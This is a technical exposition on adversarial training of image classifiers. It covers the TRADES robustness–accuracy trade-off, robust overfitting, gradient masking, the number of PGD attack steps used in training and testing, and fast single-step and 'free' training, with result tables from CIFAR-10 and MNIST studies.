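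Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the perturbed image. The clean loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6, where the weighted divergence makes up 93% of it. Ordinary adversarial training would compare only the perturbed prediction with the label, for a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

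The penalty measures how much the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images differ, whether or not they are correct. A network that gave the same output on both images, with 20% on the correct class, would have a high clean loss but no penalty. With β = 0, TRADES becomes ordinary training on clean images. With a very large β, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give every input the same output, like the constant classifier in the striped example. Because the penalty doesn't use the label, researchers can compute it on unlabelled images.

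### The training algorithm

Each training step works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every value in the image, about a quarter of one grey level.
2. Run PGD for K steps, with the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions as the loss to raise.
3. Update the weights using the clean loss plus β times the divergence at the final perturbed image.

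The attack would fail without the noise in step 1. At the clean image, the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, and so is its sign, so the image would never move. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't have this problem because its attack uses the loss against the label, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

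### What the weight does

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of β, a radius of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and ten attack steps of 0.007. They tested each network with 20 steps of 0.003. They also trained a small network on MNIST with a radius of 0.1 and 20 steps, and tested it with 40 steps. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over repeated runs.

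| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as the weight β rises. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. The change from 0.1 to 1 increases the total number of correct answers if an attacker perturbs more than 19% of the images, but the change from 4 to 5 does so only above 75%.

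On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by 0.25 points and robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points across the whole range of weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the digits are easier to classify.

Other networks follow a similar pattern. *ExGrad* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, reports that raising β from 3 to 9 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 50.23% to 53.12%. As with the training radius, raising the weight too far can lower robust accuracy. In a sweep with the smaller ResNet-10, *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that robust accuracy peaked at β = 9. At β = 15, it had fallen to 44.80%, and clean accuracy was only 72.80%.

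The best-known TRADES result comes from WRN-34-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18. With β = 6, Zhang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under a 20-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47.04% under the same attack. With β = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and robust accuracy was 49.14%. Raising β from 1 to 6 therefore added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. A TRADES entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

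The 56.61% was too high. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested the same network with AutoAttack and found a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Most of the drop came from a different attack loss. Running the original kind of attack for 1,000 steps had lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%, which made the earlier test seem thorough. Croce and Hein's improved PGD lowered it to 55.28% with the usual cross-entropy loss, and to 53.10% with a loss that targets specific wrong classes and ignores the scale of the network's outputs.

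The correction was small compared with others in the same evaluation, where 13 of 49 networks lost more than 10 points. Mądry and colleagues' network also dropped, to 44.04%, so TRADES kept a nine-point lead.

### Weight and radius compared

Changing either the weight β or the training radius ε moves a network along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When perturbations are small enough for the network's outputs to change in proportion to them, the KL divergence grows with the square of the radius. Raising ε by 20% would then raise the penalty by 44%, the same effect as raising β from 6 to about 8.6. This is only a rough estimate at 8/255, where networks are not that close to linear.

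Raising the weight is still not equivalent to raising the radius. A larger weight increases the penalty for failures inside the ball, while a larger radius also trains the network to resist perturbations outside the original ball. This extra margin may help on new images in a way that a larger weight can't.

Gowal and colleagues compared the two approaches on a WRN-28-10, measuring robust accuracy against a strong combination of attacks at 8/255. Without extra images, ordinary adversarial training at 9.6/255 reached a robust accuracy of 51.81%, compared with 51.91% for TRADES at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was about a point higher, but runs of ordinary training vary by more than that. With 500,000 extra images, TRADES was 0.7 points higher in robust accuracy and one point lower in clean accuracy. A slightly larger radius therefore gives nearly all of the robustness benefit of TRADES without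 extra images, but only about a third of it with them.

In the main text, Gowal and colleagues wrote that TRADES doesn't gain from a larger radius the way ordinary adversarial training does, possibly because it already balances robustness against clean accuracy. Their appendix gives the results, in percent.

| TRADES training radius | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
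|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 86.86 | 59.21 |
| 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 85.79 | 58.64 |

The explanation fits the results with extra images, where a larger radius lowered both accuracies, but not the results without them. Without extra images, increasing the radius to 8.8/255 raised robust accuracy by 0.89 points with no loss of clean accuracy, and ordinary adversarial training gained 0.85 points from the same change. The amount of data seems to matter more than the choice of loss, possibly because networks trained on fewer images generalise less well and so have more to gain from a safety margin. However, Gowal and colleagues did not repeat the TRADES runs often enough to measure their spread.

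The loss that the attack maximises also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues kept the ordinary training loss but let the attack maximise KL divergence, clean accuracy without extra images rose from 84.85% to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. When they used TRADES with an attack on the label, robust accuracy rose by 0.85 points without extra images and fell by 0.47 points with extra images.

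*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) suggests that a large penalty weight may partly make up for imperfect training. It found that linear classifiers are most robust when the weight is vanishingly small, provided the radius is right. On CIFAR-10, TRADES instead became less robust as the weight shrank. The paper proposes that smaller weights should work better with a large enough network and enough training, but it did not test this.

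Other methods have their own trade-off settings, such as the margin ρ in DALE. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) varied ρ from 0.1 to 1.1. Larger values lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as larger values of β do in TRADES. At ρ = 0.8, DALE's clean accuracy was 4.3 points higher than that of TRADES.

### Early stopping and the size of the advantage

The nine-point lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues overstates what the TRADES loss contributes. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, makes networks less robust on new images if it runs for too long, an effect they call robust overfitting. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of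 the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the training loss kept falling.

TRADES overfits in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published code to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. They then stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best point, and the resulting network had a robust error of 42.3% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements over ordinary adversarial training.

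They used test images to choose when to stop training, which tends to make results look better than they are. But the choice of images made little difference in a separate experiment with a smaller network, where the robust error was 46.9% using 1,000 held-out training images and 46.7% using test images.

Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, stopped both methods early and found that TRADES had a robust accuracy 1.11 points higher than ordinary adversarial training without extra images and 1.04 points higher with them. Under a 40-step attack, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES had almost identical robust accuracies, 53.87% and 53.85%. The gap appeared only under a stronger combination of attacks, which lowered the accuracies to 50.80% and 51.91%. This may be why Rice and colleagues, who used attacks of 10 and 20 steps, saw no advantage.

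When both methods stop early and use the same network, TRADES is probably about one point more robust than Rice and colleagues' method and about two points less accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, Rice and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, but it was a WRN-34-20, twice as wide as Zhang and colleagues' network. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, that extra width added 1.7 points.

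### Unstable training at low weights

TRADES training can also make a network look more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. In a normal run, robust accuracy was 24.4% under a ten-step attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In an unstable run, it was 28.7% under the ten-step attack but 10.4% under AutoAttack. Choosing between these networks by the ten-step attack would have selected the one less robust to AutoAttack.

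The cause was gradient masking. Most of the drop came from Square Attack, a random search in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under the ten-step attack was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, at a learning rate of 0.1. Batch size is the number of images per weight update.

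| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Instability was also more common with more classes. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none were at 3 or 6. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most researchers do, removed the instability on CIFAR-100 at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where all three runs had about 29% accuracy under the ten-step attack and 5% under AutoAttack.

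The design of the loss offers a plausible explanation. Ordinary adversarial training compares the perturbed prediction with a fixed label, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's own clean prediction. The attack perturbs the input to increase the difference between these two predictions, and the weight update then changes the network to reduce it. One way to reduce it is to make the loss surface so rugged that gradient steps no longer find harmful perturbations. In unstable epochs, the attack sometimes raised the network's accuracy on training images above its accuracy on clean ones. The gradient of the KL term also jumped in those epochs, while the gradient of the clean term stayed steady.

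To fix unstable runs, Li and colleagues proposed measuring how far the attack is from converging after each epoch and, if the value is too high, adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs.

This makes the low-weight results in Zhang and colleagues' sweep less certain. They measured robust accuracy only with a gradient attack, and they used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, settings that made instability more likely on CIFAR-100. The usual β = 6 is much safer. Teymourian and colleagues still used it in 2026, with ten attack steps, as a baseline for their method.

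### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

TRADES lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, on the assumption that some must be lost. Tsipras and colleagues' feature problem and the striped example support this assumption, because in each no classifier is both accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that such examples are a poor model of real images. Researchers choose perturbations that people barely notice, so people are accurate and robust classifiers, and an ideal network could be too.

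They instead attribute the trade-off to limited data, and use linear regression to show that extra examples can make predictions worse even when correctly labelled. Suppose the true answer always equals the first of three inputs, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit, which are all zero. If the example (1, 1, 0) is added, with the correct answer 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0), so the learner now wrongly relies on the second input. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples near the existing ones, and may distort the learned function elsewhere in a similar way.

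If this account is right, the trade-off should shrink with more data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images and a second network then trains adversarially on all the images. It gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training alone at every training-set size. They proved that robust self-training eliminates the trade-off in linear regression.

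Extra data has reduced the trade-off for real networks but not removed it. Gowal and colleagues raised clean accuracy to about 91% by training on extra images, but this is still below the 95.29% that Zhang and colleagues measured for a network of similar size after ordinary training.

Work from 2026 still treats the question as open. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists two explanations: accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data itself, or networks may rely on features that predict the label well but change under small perturbations. It also describes extra unlabelled data as a way to improve the whole trade-off. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty related to the size of the decision boundary.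 A long, winding boundary puts more inputs within an attacker's reach, as in the striped example, so this penalty favours simpler boundaries even where the true classes have complicated ones.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training brings almost no robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified boundary samples, which are images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbation on those images during training hardly changed robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing it on the other images made the network much less robust. TRADES can't make this distinction because it applies the same weight and radius to every image. Wang and colleagues' method gives boundary samples a smaller, fixed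 perturbation and adds a further consistency penalty. They report better clean and robust accuracy than TRADES and other standard methods on three datasets.

Newer methods may also shift the balance between robustness and clean accuracy in ways that don't show up under a weak attack. *ExGrad* subtracts part of the clean-loss gradient during training and limits the size of this change with a setting called R. On CIFAR-10 with the network WRN-28-4 and R = 0.8, it was more accurate than adversarial weight perturbation, an established method, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. Raising R to 1.2 increased accuracy under a 20-step attack to 59.23% but reduced it on clean images and under AutoAttack.

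## How many attack steps training needs

A few attack steps are often enough for training because the loss rises quickly during the attack and then levels off. Mądry and colleagues found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In the same settings, attacks from 100,000 random starts on one image ended at similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

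Two of the perturbations that produced these losses were typically as far apart as two random points in the ε-ball, and the angle between them was close to 90°. The loss dipped along the straight line between them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate loss maxima of almost equal height. Adversarial training is supposed to use the highest one, but if they are all about equally high, any of them will do. Mądry and colleagues also saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times on each training image, because the attack starts from a new random point in each epoch.

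These experiments can't rule out a much higher, isolated peak in the loss that gradient steps never reach. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient alone would do significantly better than PGD. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with realistic computing power. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy was only three percentage points lower under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, than under a 20-step attack.

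### What happens with too few steps

The plateau experiments used networks with either ordinary training or training against a multi-step attack. A network that trains against a weaker attack can learn a loss surface on which that attack stalls, so the loss levels off too soon. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how uneven the surface becomes using the quantity

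$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\right|$$

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on image x. The gradient at the clean image predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss by δᵀ∇ℓ(x), and γ is the largest error in that prediction anywhere in the ball. If γ is zero, the loss is linear within the ball, and one gradient is enough to find the worst perturbation. If γ is large, the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the loss a few grey levels away.

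Qin and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attack steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which is very large given that a network guessing evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. The uneven loss surface of the networks trained with one or two steps is a form of gradient masking, because it misleads attacks that take few steps.

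Gowal and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues in a footnote about their own ten-step recipe. They write that training with fewer than seven steps often produces masked gradients without special care, and that more steps brought no significant improvement. The footnote is weak evidence for a threshold of seven, because Qin and colleagues did not test that number and saw the sharp change between two and four steps. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks, but they give no figures for their claim about extra steps and don't state how many they tried.

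### Changing only the number of steps

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) provides those figures for a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1 to 20 attack steps. It covers ordinary adversarial training and the paper's own method, DALE, whose attack adds random noise at each step. The table gives accuracies in percent.

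| Training steps | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, 1-step test | Ordinary, 20-step test | DALE, clean | DALE, 20-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 52.3 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 49.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 50.6 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 54.4 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

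With ordinary adversarial training, going from one attack step to five doubled accuracy under the 20-step test and lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 points. Going from five steps to twenty took about 3.5 times the compute, added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. DALE levelled off sooner, and its result with three steps was within 1.2 points of its result with twenty. Robey and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

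Much of the early gain probably comes from letting the attack travel farther. Robey and colleagues' standard step size on CIFAR-10 was 2/255, and they appear to have kept it for this experiment. An attack starting from the clean image would need four steps to reach the edge of the ball. The networks trained with one to three steps resemble networks trained at a smaller radius. Their clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 91.3% for training at 2/255 and 88.3% at 4/255.

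*TAET* (2025), which studies training on a version of CIFAR-10 with far fewer images in some classes than in others, has an even clearer example. Going from five attack steps in training to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. Further steps helped much less. AutoAttack accuracy was 31.36% with 20 steps, 33.17% with 30 and 32.20% with 40, while the time per epoch rose from 85 seconds with ten steps to 270 with 40.

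The step size in this sweep was apparently 1/255, because the ten-step results match those listed for 1/255 in a separate comparison of step sizes. The attack begins almost exactly at the clean image, so five steps reach only about 5/255, and the five-step network would never have trained on a full 8/255 perturbation. Ten steps of 1/255 are enough to cover the radius, and doubling the step size to 2/255 left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged, at 31.05%. The 37.74% listed for 3/255 is probably an error, because it is higher than the same network's 36.20% under plain PGD, which is normally an easier test than AutoAttack.

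Several smaller steps give a different result from one step, even when the single step can reach the edge. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) compares one-step and seven-step training under the ℓ2 norm. The experiments used a ResNet-50 with a training radius ε of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad categories. The single step had length 1.5ε and each of the seven steps had length 2.5ε/7, or about 0.36ε, so both attacks could reach the edge from the centre.

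Goodwin and colleagues then tested each network at a range of ℓ2 radii with a 20-step attack and ten restarts. The one-step networks were more accurate than the seven-step networks at small test radii and less accurate at large ones. Balaji and colleagues saw a similar crossover between networks trained at small and large radii, so training with a cruder attack may work somewhat like training at a smaller radius. One-step training took less than a third of the time, at 2.9 hours instead of 9.1 on CIFAR-10 and 39.8 instead of 127.5 on Restricted ImageNet. Goodwin and colleagues used only one training radius per dataset, so their results can't show how the crossover moves as the training radius grows.

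### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

Some images fool the network after one attack step and others only after many, but a fixed number of steps treats them all alike. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which ends each attack soon after it succeeds.

1. Start PGD with a maximum of K steps, and check the network's prediction before each step.
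2. Once the prediction is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
3. If the prediction stays correct, continue for all K steps.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

With τ = 0, the attack stops as soon as it fools the network. With τ = K, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that attack steps after the model's first mistake push an image so far into another class's region that the model has trouble fitting both that image and the class's ordinary images. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations of the two classes overlapped heavily after a full 20-step attack, but much less when the attack stopped at the first mistake. As τ, the number of steps allowed after the first mistake, increased, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off above about τ = 2. They concluded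 that τ need not exceed 3.

In friendly adversarial training, the attack also grows longer as the network improves, because the network becomes harder to fool. Earlier methods used an explicit schedule, or curriculum. Cai, Liu and Song's curriculum adversarial training (2018) raises the number of PGD steps during training. In 2019, Yisen Wang and others argued that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their dynamic adversarial training measures how close the attack is to converging, and requires better convergence in later epochs.

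Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using WRN-32-10 networks and a test radius of 8/255. The results for the first three methods come from the 2019 paper on dynamic training. The table gives accuracies in percent. The C&W attack uses a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | C&W |
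|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum training | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic training | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| Friendly training, radius 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly training, radius 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At the usual radius, friendly training raised clean accuracy by two points and left accuracy under PGD and C&W almost unchanged. Curriculum training lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely raised accuracy under PGD. Dynamic training's accuracy was 7.4 points higher than ordinary training's under FGSM, but only 2.9 points higher under PGD and 0.5 under C&W.

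Friendly training also worked with a larger training radius of 16/255, where it kept a clean accuracy of 87% and its accuracy under PGD was 3.7 points higher than at 8/255. The larger radius presumably works because many of the attacks stop long before they have moved an image by 16/255.

The methods also differed in other training settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of the attack steps. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the settings of about twenty such methods and found that learning rates, training lengths and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) varied widely. A slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. They then tested friendly training's early stopping on ResNet-18 with all other settings fixed, using three schedules that each raised τ by one at two chosen epochs.

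| Attack during training | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

Stopping each attack at the model's first mistake raised clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowered accuracy by less than one point under PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The steps after the first mistake therefore add some robustness, which PGD, the weaker test, largely fails to detect. Early stopping may still be worthwhile, because with the first schedule it gives more correct answers overall unless an attacker perturbs more than about 68% of the images.

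### Starting without an attack

The early epochs may need no attack at all. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) trained a WRN-28-10 adversarially on CIFAR-10, then attacked the finished network with perturbations computed from weights saved during training. The finished network classified images with perturbations from the early epochs almost as well as clean images, and the perturbations became much more harmful only around the first cut in the learning rate. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the early attacks add little. But the finished network had trained on similar attacks, which might be why it resisted them.

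Their second experiment is more convincing because it removed the early attacks altogether, training on clean images first and switching to ten-step attacks at various epochs. When they switched before the learning rate fell, clean and robust accuracy matched or exceeded those of full adversarial training. Switching later lowered both, apparently because the network could no longer adapt enough. They therefore proposed switching automatically once the loss on clean images flattens, and reported training up to 2.5 times faster with comparable accuracy.

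*TAET* similarly uses 40 epochs of ordinary training followed by 60 of adversarial training. The first stage raised clean accuracy by 7.19 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.04 points compared with adversarial training throughout. Increasing the radius gradually seems to matter less. Pang and colleagues raised it from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and both clean and AutoAttack accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline.

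### Test attacks need more steps than training attacks

A final test usually needs more attack steps than training does. It can use them because it runs only once, whereas the training attack runs on every image in every epoch. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under 20. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 93.2% under a 40-step attack to 91.8% under 100 steps, and to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts.

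A weak test can hide almost all the difference between two networks. In Robey and colleagues' sweep, the networks trained with one step and with 20 steps differed by 2.1 points under a one-step test but by 24.6 points under a 20-step test. A much lower score on a multi-step test than on a one-step test suggests that a network was trained with too few steps. The network trained with one step, for example, fell from 52.3% to 23.7%.

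Twenty PGD steps in testing may still be too few, even when training used ten. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network, WRN-70-16, with extra images and MART, a training method whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The network's robust accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. Gowal and colleagues attribute such drops to moderate gradient masking, in which PGD follows misleading gradients and misses more harmful perturbations within the same radius.

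The stronger test consisted of three attacks. Two were versions of AutoPGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting form of PGD, with different losses and 100 steps from each of five starting points. The third, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts. Under this test, MART had no clear advantage over ordinary adversarial training on a WRN-28-10. Without extra images, robust accuracy was 51.93% for MART and 50.80% for ordinary adversarial training. With extra images, it was 58.25% and 58.41%.

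Evaluating with a weak attack can also rank methods in the wrong order. Qin and colleagues trained a WRN-28-8 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and with their own method, which adds a penalty on γ to keep the loss surface close to linear. Ordinary training had higher accuracy under a 20-step attack (56.76% against 54.24%), but their method had higher accuracy under their strongest attack, which also targets each wrong class in turn (51.13% against 48.79%).

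### Why the number depends on the radius

Training uses enough attack steps when adding more improves accuracy under a strong test by no more than the variation between repeated runs. For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, that number is between five and ten. The evidence for five comes from 20-step tests rather than stronger ones, so ten is safer.

Larger radii generally need more steps, and researchers' recipes follow this pattern. The last column of the table gives the total distance the attack can travel as a multiple of the radius.

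| Source | Dataset | Radius ε | Training steps | Step size α | Kα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

For ImageNet at 16/255, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) used 30 training steps of 1/255, which add up to 1.9ε, and tested with 2,000 steps. These recipes didn't come from sweeping step counts at each radius, so they don't show that fewer steps would have failed.

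Larger steps would let the attack cover a larger radius in the same number of steps, but each step would rely on its gradient over a longer distance. For a smooth loss, the change that the gradient predicts grows in proportion to the radius, while the leading error in that prediction grows with the square of the radius, so the attack has to recompute the gradient more often at larger radii.

More steps can't make up for a training radius that is too small. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, using 20 attack steps at a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. Under a test attack at 0.1, the loss levelled off within 20 steps on both networks, at 0.388 and 0.440, and their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. At a test radius of 0.2, however, the network trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, compared with 68.24%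 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But the curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust, so the results more directly show that a plateau at one radius doesn't guarantee robustness at a larger one.

At small radii, training with one attack step may be enough. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close enough to linear across the ball for single-step FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. At larger radii, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD.

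## Single-step training and why it collapses at larger radii

Training with one attack step takes only about twice as much compute as ordinary training. But plain FGSM training had produced networks with no robustness to PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and most researchers had given up on it. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point, but that it could still fail suddenly and completely.

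### One step from a random start

Their method draws a random perturbation from the ε-ball, takes one step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result back to the ball. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a PreActResNet-18. All used the same fast schedule, with a learning rate that rises and falls once over a few dozen epochs and 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. The test attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starts. Accuracies are percentages.

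| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

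The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, and a slightly larger step added two more points. Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training was as effective as PGD training. That is true if the comparison is with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. Under the same schedule and test, seven-step training was 4.6 points more robust than single-step training.

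Seven-step training took 105 seconds per epoch and single-step training took 25, a ratio of about four. This matches the K + 1 rule, under which seven-step training takes eight units of work and single-step training takes two. The gap in total time is larger because the seven-step run also used more epochs.

To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST and used exact verification, which proves for each image whether any perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. At a radius of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of images safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Exact verification is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so robustness there was measured with attacks.

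### Free adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al.) introduced the method in the fifth row of the table. It avoids a separate backward pass for the attack by computing the gradients for the weights and the image in the same pass, which adds almost no computation.

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the images.
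2. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move the perturbation by ε in the direction of the second gradient's sign, and clip it to the ball.
3. Repeat on the same batch m times, usually eight, and then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

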